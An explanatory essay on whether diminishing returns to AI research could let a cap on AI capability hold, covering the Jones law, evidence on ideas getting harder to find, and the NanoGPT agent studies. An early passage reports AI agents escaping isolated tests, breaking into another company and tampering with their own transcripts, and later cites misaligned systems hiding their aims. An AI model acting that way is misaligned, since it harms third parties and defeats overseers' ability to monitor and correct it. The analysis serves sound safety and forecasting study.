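# Diminishing returns to AI research and whether a cap on AI capability could hold

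## Holding AI at human level, and how research progress is modelled

A capability cap is a deliberate limit that keeps the most capable AI systems at or below a chosen level. The best-known proposals would set that level at roughly the ability of human experts, and hold it there while researchers learn to make such systems safe. Whether a cap could last depends partly on treaties and inspections, and partly on how AI research progresses. In most fields the easy discoveries come first, and each further unit of research work yields less improvement than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. Steeply diminishing returns would help a cap last by slowing the discovery of methods that could break it. Very large numbers of AI systems doing the research themselves would speed up their discovery. Economists have a fairly simple equation for weighing the two effects against each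 other.

### Why stop at human level

The case for holding AI at human level begins with the risk of mistakes that nobody can undo. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is still largely trial and error. Developers run a system, watch it misbehave and correct it. In 2026, for example, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing cybersecurity tests in isolation set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This was a bad failure, but people found it and could still respond. They might not get a second attempt with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, because a system with the wrong aims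 could stop people from correcting it.

So the proposal is to learn from weaker systems. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues against waiting to pause until AI reaches human level, but gives the two usual reasons for waiting, which are that AI is not catastrophically dangerous until after that point and that human-level AI will help with safety research.

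The most detailed plan for holding AI at human level is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

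Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave several reasons why it would take years in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. A misaligned system that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until hiding it no longer matters, so developers cannot simply test for the problem and patch it. Developers may also have to stop several times as they increase capability and redo training runs, perhaps with a different design, and those delays add up. Safety measures may themselves take time, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the work. He finds a few years plausible with a billion human-level AI researchers that think a hundred times faster than people and honestly try to help.

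That last estimate also shows the difficulty, because the AI researchers that make the plan workable could also work on building stronger AI. In *AI 2040*'s scenario without a deal, only two months separate top-expert-level AI from superintelligence, according to a passage quoted in *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the plan. Dickens argues that automated research may favour capability over safety, because improvements in capability are easier to measure and AI tends to be best at whatever is easy to measure. Automated research would also be harder to police if someone in a garage with the latest model could do what used to take a team of PhDs.

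A cap at human level therefore has to hold just when research labour becomes abundant. This doesn't show that stopping earlier would be easier to sustain. The AI Futures Project worries that a treaty imposing an immediate and complete halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, before anyone had expert-level AI to help with safety work, and that the race would then resume.

Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how much research labour AI could supply. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times higher or lower. Even the low end, two million, far exceeds the thousands that leading companies now employ.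 The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems, though it may cost more at first.

### Computing power and algorithms

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, separates two sources of AI progress. One is computing power, which grows through better chips and more spending on larger clusters of them. The other is software, which covers training techniques, model designs and everything else that gets more out of the same chips. One reason to separate them is that more research labour does not produce more chips, or at least not quickly. Multiplying the two gives what Epoch AI calls effective compute. If a developer with a fixed set of chips makes its methods twice as efficient, the effect is much the same as keeping the old methods and buying twice as many chips.

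The two sources of progress differ in how quickly they can grow and how easily a government can monitor them. New hardware often takes years because it depends on building factories and data centres, while a company can use a better algorithm almost at once. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. Algorithms are harder to monitor because they can spread as easily as any other idea. A limit on chips alone would therefore leave algorithms free to improve.

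Algorithmic efficiency, written A, doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given AI performance halves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computing power needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of A, or one every nine months. The pace depends a good deal on the measure used, though, and Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate of one doubling every four and a half months.

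### The Jones law

The economist Charles Jones proposed a law of idea production in 1995, to describe how technology advances across a whole economy. Applied to AI algorithms it reads:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

On the left, dA/dt is the speed of progress, or how much efficiency rises per unit of time. E is research effort, the total work that people and AI systems put in. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall scale and depends on the units used for effort and time.

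Lambda (λ) accounts for duplicated work. If λ were one, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. In practice, researchers working at the same time repeat each other's work and get in each other's way, so λ is usually set below one. If λ is 0.8, doubling E multiplies the speed by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

Beta (β) describes fishing out, the tendency of improvements to get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

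growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

With effort held fixed, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. There is no fishing out if β is zero, and difficulty rises faster the larger β is.

In an invented field, A, E and θ all start at 1, time is measured in years, λ is 0.8 and β is 1. A constant staff adds one unit of efficiency each year, so efficiency takes one year to double from 1 to 2, two years from 2 to 4, and four years from 4 to 8. The researchers' absolute output stays the same, but the growth rate falls because each unit they add is a smaller share of the existing total. To restore the initial growth rate once A has reached 2, the field would need E^0.8 to double, which takes about 2.4 times the staff.

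The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, or r, summarises this trade-off. In the invented field, r is 0.8. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In an ordinary industry, a low r means that progress keeps its pace only if firms keep hiring more researchers.

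### When AI supplies the effort

The idea that machines might add to the research workforce is older than the Jones law. The British mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good also addressed the idea of stopping at human level, which a speaker on British television had called pointless in 1962 because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

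Good's argument establishes that a feedback loop exists, but "unquestionably" is too strong because he made no allowance for diminishing returns. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a better designer faces a harder design problem, and the feedback may weaken with each round. Cunningham and colleagues make this criticism of Good's passage. The outcome depends on how fast designers improve relative to how fast the design problem gets harder, and the Jones law gives a way to compare the two rates.

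Suppose that AI systems do all of the research and that the stock of computing power, c, stays fixed. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, E = c · A, and putting this into the Jones law gives:

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of efficiency proportional to A^(λ−β). Whether growth slows or speeds up therefore depends on whether λ is smaller or larger than β, or equivalently whether r is below or above one. When β is larger, difficulty rises faster than the new AI labour can offset, and growth slows. When the two are equal, these effects cancel and A grows at a constant percentage rate. When λ is larger, each gain in efficiency adds more than enough AI labour to offset the added difficulty, and growth speeds up with hardware and human labour held fixed. Many authors call this self-sustaining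 acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

The table gives one example of each regime. In all three, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. They differ only in how strong the fishing-out effect is.

| Regime | β | r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r below one | 1.0 | 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years |
| r equal to one | 0.8 | 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
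| r above one | 0.6 | 1.33 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the top row, where r is below one, growth slows but does not halt. This is easy to misread because Epoch AI uses the word "fizzle" for this regime, and Cunningham and colleagues write of growth "fizzling out". In the example, efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in 20 years, along a curve that follows the fifth power of time, and the equation sets no upper limit on it. A human staff of fixed size, with the same β of 1 and the same first year, would need 1,023 years for the same ten doublings. A true plateau, in which the best AI capability stays roughly level, would have to come from something outside the equation, such as a physical limit or an enforced ban.

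Progress also does not keep slowing if computing power keeps growing. If c rises at a steady rate and r is below one, efficiency settles into steady growth at r/(1−r) times that rate. For an r of 0.8, efficiency grows four times as fast as computing power.

If the bottom row is taken literally, its doublings shorten so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The claim is only that the curve might fit for a while, possibly over a very wide range of capability, before some limit takes hold. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below one because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far off they are. (Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, so the values in that paper are not comparable with the ones here.)

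How far we can rely on these regimes depends on the step E = c · A. It holds exactly if A measures the cost of running a model, since halving that cost doubles the number of copies. But the existing estimates of r for AI, which fall on both sides of one, mostly rest on the cost of training. Cheaper training yields better AI researchers, not more of them, and Chan and colleagues concede that treating a gain in quality as a proportional gain in numbers is questionable. A thousand mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one, in which case the feedback is stronger than the equation implies. Ord similarly argues that the equation describes an explosion of labour at a fixed level of intelligence, and so perhaps a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming smarter. But the derivation treats research as pure thought, and Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates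 the case for acceleration if progress also needs experiments that better software does not make much cheaper.

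## Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The Jones law allows for fishing out, but the strength of the effect has to be measured. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones (who proposed the law) and colleagues (2020) measured it in computer chips, farm crops, medicine, publicly traded companies and the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, research effort had risen steeply while the pace of improvement had stayed flat or fallen. Their best-known figure is that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what the data show, though economists disagree much more about how to interpret them.

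### How the study measures research

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model assumes that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology improving by the same percentage every year. Bloom and colleagues test that assumption by dividing a technology's percentage growth rate by the research effort behind it, a ratio they call research productivity. In the Jones law without duplication (λ = 1), research productivity equals θ · A^(−β). It stays constant if β is zero, as Romer assumed, and falls as technology advances if β is positive.

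For most cases, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort by dividing research spending by the average income of university graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. In Clancy's example, scientists earn $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, so a budget of $20 million in 1950 and one of $80 million in 2000 both come to 1,000 "effective" researchers. This is not a headcount, because part of the money goes on equipment and materials, but it does adjust for talent, since less able recruits earn less and so add less to the total.

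### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The figures for each case come from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues and differ slightly from the published ones. Chips are the clearest case because progress has been so regular. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. If research effort in 1971 counts as 1, research productivity that year was 35 ÷ 1, or 35. By 2014 effort had risen to 18 and growth was still about 35% a year, so productivity was 35 ÷ 18, a little under 2. That is a fall of about 6.8% a year, enough to halve productivity every ten years or so.

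Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing that 6.8% annual fall by the 35% annual growth in chip density, which gives about 0.2. At that value, each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next one by about 15%. Density doubled roughly 21 times over the period, and 15% compounded 21 times comes to about 18. Effort had to rise eighteenfold, even with a small β, because chips improved by a factor of about three million.

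The multiple depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues get 8 to 26, depending on how they separate chip research from the other work of big electronics firms. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects one company's growth. Borrowing discoveries from other fields, such as materials science, would make chip researchers look more productive, so it could explain a decline in their productivity only if they had come to borrow less.

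Crops have improved much more slowly and show much steeper diminishing returns. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, effort on breeding and engineering better seeds rose about 23-fold for both corn and soybeans. Corn's research productivity fell 52-fold counting only seed research, and 12-fold counting pesticide and herbicide research as well. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity rose when pesticide and herbicide research is included.

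Plant breeders have other aims besides yield, such as resistance to pests and drought. Clancy accepts this in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a post in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, but doubts that it explains much of the apparent fall in research productivity. Corn research could be as productive as ever only if the share of it that leads to better yields had fallen by 83 to 95%.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure output in years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage. They measure effort in clinical trials or publications. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. These measures are less reliable than transistor counts, since a rise in the number of papers need not mean an equal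 rise in real effort. For all cancers together, research productivity fell nearly fivefold between 1975 and 2006 when effort is measured by trials, but only 1.2-fold when it is measured by all publications. Productivity also rose until the mid-1980s and fell only after that. For new drugs, effort rose ninefold after 1970 while the number of approvals showed little trend. Productivity had fallen elevenfold by 2007, then partly recovered, for an overall fivefold fall.

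Case studies like these might miss the main source of progress. Clancy reports Guzey and Rischel's argument that technology advances mostly when people invent new kinds of things. For example, people made travel faster by inventing the car rather than by breeding much faster horses. If Guzey and Rischel are right, returns could diminish within every technology without diminishing overall.

Bloom and colleagues have two broader measures that partly answer this. One compares publicly traded companies' research effort with their growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker, whatever the company makes. By this measure, research productivity falls by about 9% a year on average. Many things besides research affect a company's sales, so this evidence would not be convincing alone. But other researchers have found the same pattern in Germany and China, according to Clancy's newsletter.

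For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. This measure includes new industries as well as old ones. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

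The table shows the main results from Bloom and colleagues. They give no β for medicine, because its output is not a percentage growth rate.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
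| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Breast cancer, per trial | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |
| Company sales | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

### Percentage gains or absolute gains

Outside medicine, all of these results treat a constant percentage improvement as a constant output of ideas. In *Should-Read*, a short web note written as soon as the working paper came out, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) agreed that ideas were getting harder to find by this measure but asked why it should be the benchmark.

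Clancy explains the disagreement with a simplified history of corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year. Yields started near 100 bushels and ended near 150, so annual growth fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would conclude from the falling growth rate that ideas got harder to find, while someone who counts bushels would say that nothing had changed. This is the case where β equals one in the Jones law.

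Bloom and colleagues admit that they chose their definition partly for convenience, and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But they also have a theoretical reason for it. In one standard kind of growth model, a fixed quantity of real resources produces a fixed absolute gain, as the critics suppose. Those resources include computers and laboratory equipment, which get better and cheaper as the economy grows. The model therefore predicts that a fixed number of researchers with ever better tools will make larger and larger absolute gains, enough to keep the percentage rate constant, but this doesn't match the data.

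The benchmark matters more in some cases than in others. The absolute gain per researcher rises over time if β is below one and falls if β is above one. For chips, β is 0.2, and each effective researcher in 2014 accounted for more than 150,000 times as many added transistors per chip as in 1971, so chip ideas have become far easier to find in absolute terms. For company sales, β is close to one, so the absolute gain per researcher has stayed about the same. Corn and the whole economy have a β well above one, and their research productivity has fallen on either measure. For the economy, it has fallen more than tenfold even in absolute terms. The medical results already count absolute gains, so this objection does not apply to them.

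More recent work supports DeLong's doubts about percentages. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon find strong evidence that US total factor productivity grows by fairly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If so, a slow decline in the percentage growth rate needs no special explanation. The 23-fold rise in research effort still needs one, because constant effort should have been enough to produce constant gains.

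For AI, the size of β matters more than the definition of "harder", because comparing β with λ gives the same result whichever benchmark is used.

### Counting patents instead of growth

A more serious challenge is that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of observing them, so anything else that holds growth back will look like a shortage of ideas. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and the breeders would look unproductive.

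In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to test separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still go with growth. They matched patents to US Census Bureau records on companies from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. A company that increased its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s.

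More patents might only mean more trivial patents, so Fort and colleagues also count "breakthrough" patents, whose text is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones, and citations from other companies' patents. Both measures were higher per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom and then dropped back.

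Companies whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this association was about three times as strong in the 2010s as in the late 1970s. But the growth that remains after allowing for a company's patents, size and age has declined since the early 1990s. Something common to all companies seems to be slowing growth, and Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from each other's ideas.

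The Asterisk essay, which draws on a 2025 draft of the study, attributes the problem to markets. It cites evidence that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones, so good ideas earn less than they used to. This explanation is plausible, but Fort and colleagues did not test it. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, adds slower growth in the labour supply and the political influence of large incumbents as possible causes.

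This is good evidence that American companies still get plenty of patents for their money, but much weaker evidence against fishing out in the sense of the Jones law. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research spending, while Bloom and colleagues would use the percentage growth in the stock of ideas instead of an absolute number. Under the Jones law with λ equal to one, absolute output per researcher rises whenever β is below one. A field like chips would therefore produce more and more patents per researcher while each percentage gain got harder. Fort and colleagues recognise that a larger flow of patents does not guarantee a higher growth rate, but reply that the stock of patents has been growing faster. However, research spending roughly tripled over their period, so the growth rate of the stock would also have had to triple for research productivity, as Bloom and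 colleagues define it, to stay constant.

Their results are also less uniform than the title suggests. Among publicly traded companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied, patents per research dollar ended lower than they started. After adjusting for changes in research spending, Fort and colleagues find a significant decline in the average number of patents per company, but not in citations or breakthroughs. Patent counts also leave out inventions that companies keep secret.

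*The Rising Returns to R&D* reports that research by US manufacturers paid off better in 2018 than in 1976, but that rivals now displace each innovation sooner. So companies could earn more from research even if their industry advanced no faster.

Other measures of new ideas suggest a slowdown. Clancy's review reports that nearly 90% of science Nobel prizes before the 1970s went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. The variety of phrases in the titles of scientific papers, a rough guide to how many topics scientists are exploring, has declined since 2005. The list of most-cited papers also changes more slowly in large fields. These measures are all proxies, as patents are, but they make it hard to settle the question with patents alone.

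In their 2017 paper, Bloom and Jones allowed for explanations other than a shortage of ideas. Established companies may be spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position, or a decline in basic research may have made other research less productive. These explain the company sales data better than the chip data, because chipmakers adopted denser designs on schedule for decades and each doubling of density still took more research than the last.

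### Harder ideas without stagnation

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, argues in *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* that progress need not stop even if ideas do get harder to find. He points out that Romer's assumption has the odd implication that the handful of gentleman scientists and inventors at work two centuries ago could have kept growth going by themselves. Instead, research grew into a huge profession, and growth continued.

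Crawford also repeats a calculation of Romer's. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for the previous thousand years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, far too little to live on. So growth must have been much slower for most of that time and sped up later, even though the easiest discoveries presumably came first. More people were looking for new ideas, and they could build on everything found before.

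Under the Jones law, too, steady growth in effort sustains steady progress, with an r of about 0.3 for the whole economy and about 5 for chips. Progress slows when effort stops growing. With human researchers, a slowdown is hard to avoid eventually, because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever, and once it stops rising, effort can grow only as fast as the population.

### What carries over to AI

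Machine learning followed the same pattern when people did all the research. Clancy's newsletter describes a 2020 master's thesis by Besiroglu, who compared progress on standard tests in computer vision, language and learning on graphs with the number of people publishing on each topic. In computer vision, research effort grew about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up.

Research effort could grow faster in AI than in the older cases. Chip research took 43 years to expand 18-fold. If the thousands of researchers at leading AI companies became two million, the low end of the estimate by Chan and colleagues, effort would expand several hundredfold, possibly within a few years. If AI research became harder at the rate chip research did, with productivity halving every ten years, a hundredfold increase in effort would offset nearly 70 years of rising difficulty at the old pace of progress.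 But the old pace would not last, because the extra researchers would also use up the easier improvements sooner.

This comparison probably overstates how powerful automated research would be, because Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of effective researchers from research spending, some of which bought equipment. Moore's law was sustained by large increases in both labour and equipment, so the chip figures don't show that 18 times as many engineers could have kept it going in the laboratories of 1971. Automation would multiply the labour in AI research without increasing computing power at nearly the same rate.

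Some of the measured difficulty may be peculiar to humans. As knowledge accumulates, new researchers have to study longer and specialise more before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting older at their first patent and working in larger teams. A trained AI model can be copied along with everything it has learned, so each new AI researcher would not have to repeat that study. Nobody knows how much of β is due to this growing need for study and specialisation.

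The dispute over patents and growth matters less for a capability cap than for economic forecasts. EIG argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, millions of AI researchers are exactly what the economy needs, and that if Fort and colleagues are right, the new ideas would still face the existing obstacles to spreading. But an AI developer can use a better algorithm in its own next model without waiting for other companies to adopt it. So chip density, a direct measure of a technology, is probably a better guide to AI than company sales or national productivity.

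This is still only one case, and β ranges from 0.2 for chips to about 7 for corn. If λ is 0.8 and AI research is fully automated, progress would keep accelerating on its own with a β near 0.2 but slow rapidly with a β near 7. Determining which outcome is more likely requires evidence from AI research itself.

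## How the easy gains in AI research run out

AI developers have already used up some of their easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples. The first is removing duplicate text. Pages collected from the web contain many copies of the same passages, and training on the copies wastes computing power, so developers now delete them first. The second is balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. An influential rule from 2020 favoured size too heavily. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule that became known as Chinchilla scaling.

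Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, at the scale typical of notable models in 2023, the new balance cut the computing power needed for a training run by a factor of 3.7. Researchers can make each of the two corrections only once, so any further gain has to come from another idea.

### Ceilings and growth spurts

Other gains come in many steps but have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, better programming can at most double its speed, and seven successive gains of 10% would nearly do that. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

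When one component of training nears its limit, human researchers can work on another. AI systems may find that harder, because they will probably be much better at improving some components than others. Cunningham and colleagues work out what happens if training has two components and AI can improve only the second.

Suppose that each of the two components uses 50 units of computing power. If AI makes the second one ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement lowers the total only to 50.5. A 1% gain in the second component improves overall efficiency by about 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after the first tenfold improvement.

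Progress may still speed up for a while, since the feedback from better AI to faster research could be strong enough to sustain itself at first. This feedback weakens as the second component shrinks to a small part of the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speed-up a growth spurt. It stalls unless AI also starts to speed up work on the first component. Their model holds that component fixed for simplicity, though in practice people would go on improving it at their own pace. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking results takes few resources, such as in making trained models run faster, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures, where checking takes many more.

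### The apple-picking model

Even within one component, some improvements are harder for AI to find than others. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare improvements to apples on a tree. Human researchers can reach all the apples. An AI agent (a system that works through a task on its own) is like a robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches.

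Let s be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Spending on people and agents is x_H and x_A, and k_H and k_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then:

apples left = s · e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1 − s) · e^(−k_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The second covers the high ones, which only people pick. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for s, but it has nothing to do with duplication.)

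In a hypothetical example, agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. The table shows how many apples remain if a developer spends the whole budget on either agents or people.

| Budget | Left after people only | Left after agents only |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 82% | 75% |
| $500,000 | 61% | 63% |
| $1 million | 37% | 60% |
| $2 million | 14% | 60% |

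Agents are ahead at first, but people overtake them at about $440,000, and agents never pick more than 40% of the apples, whatever the budget. A developer does best by starting with agents and switching to people once an extra dollar buys equal progress from either, which in this example happens after about $200,000.

Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026 agents could improve an already well-optimised algorithm as much as a professional would in a week to a month. An agent's work does not accumulate as a person's does, so running the same agent again would not add another month's progress. Agents can still beat the best human result, because people look for both easy and hard improvements and miss some of the easy ones.

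In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days trying about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when tuning the model by hand. He called them real but not groundbreaking research, and many were small adjustments to settings.

In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI can reach higher branches, so progress jumps with each generation instead of speeding up permanently. Overall progress may still look smooth, because developers release models often and people also use AI in their own work.

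The Jones law cannot represent any of this because it sums up the state of a technology in one number, A. A shallow improvement and a deep one count the same if they raise efficiency equally. The apple-picking model separately tracks the improvements left within the agent's reach and those beyond it. In this model, human effort can still follow the Jones law, but the returns to agents' effort fall faster. If the model is right, a value of β measured on human researchers could overstate how productive automated research is.

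Agents that work on AI can also extend their own reach. Suppose clearing one extra foot of the tree makes the next robot half a foot taller. The robots then grow by a foot, half a foot, a quarter of a foot and so on, never gaining more than two feet in total. If clearing a foot adds a foot and a half, they grow faster and faster until they reach a part of the tree with fewer apples. Cunningham and Shetty state the same condition using an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Progress sustains itself if each doubling of the time horizon leads to improvements that more than double it in the next generation.

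They call this version of their model a proof of concept, and nobody knows how the apples are distributed. They guess that agents will find it relatively hard to improve pretraining, the initial stage in which an AI learns from a huge body of general text, because testing an idea at full scale is slow and expensive. Better prompts and tools for existing AI models should be easier to develop. Tadepalli adds that their model treats AI labour as abundant, so it leaves out how much labour a fixed stock of chips can supply.

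### Agents and people in the NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a way to compare agents with people. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds.

METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit where both Cunningham and Shetty work, classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from (METR 2026). Only one of the first 20 relied on an idea that contestants had invented, while the others applied or adapted techniques from elsewhere. Among later records, a third relied on inventions. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas contributed another factor of 3.0, and inventions another 1.6. This pattern is consistent with fishing out, in which the easiest ideas are used up first, although contestants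 were still inventing new kinds of model components in 2026.

In a follow-up study of the contest, METR (2026) estimated that a 1% speed-up cost roughly $200 in human labour up to about the nineteenth record, and about $2,500 after that. The early figure understates the full cost because it leaves out the original work of developing the imported techniques.

The later figure then stayed flat while training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. Taken at face value, that implies a β of about zero, or no fishing out. This surprised METR, which doubts it would hold over a wider range. Two prolific contestants said their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find, so the two trends may have cancelled out. The data on effort are also poor. They come from interviews about six records and from an AI judge that estimated hours of work from the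 code, and the judge's estimates agreed only weakly with the contestants' reports.

METR mainly aimed to measure an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher make equal progress. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. For the human researcher, METR used the $2,500 figure, which assumes 16 hours of work at $150 an hour.

To test AI agents, METR gave six models the record-holding code from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on running the model and on chips for experiments. METR then ran every claimed improvement at least 40 more times, because training times vary by chance. The apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, was noise. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

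Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Gains of this size match one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes behind 60% of Opus's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR estimates that all the human work on the contest is worth about $250,000.

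The results fit the apple-picking model fairly well, since agents made most of their progress early. Returns on further spending fell steeply, but the newer models were still finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget brought a similar gain.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% speed-up costs people. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR also counted chip time for agents but not for people, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs. The starting code already contained some AI-made improvements, so other agents had already found some of the easy gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the newest generation of models could change the result. METR also did not test people and agents working together.

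Public evidence from other optimisation problems points the same way. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. It reports that the discovery of security flaws accelerated sharply but the discovery of optimisations did not accelerate dramatically, according to a passage reproduced in Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*. AI companies may, however, be making discoveries that they don't publish.

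### Where the large gains came from

The gains that transformed AI were much larger than a 1% speed-up in a small contest. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues first removed individual innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it needed to predict text equally well. Most innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older kind of model, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even after adding estimates from other studies for innovations they did not test, they could explain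 less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale.

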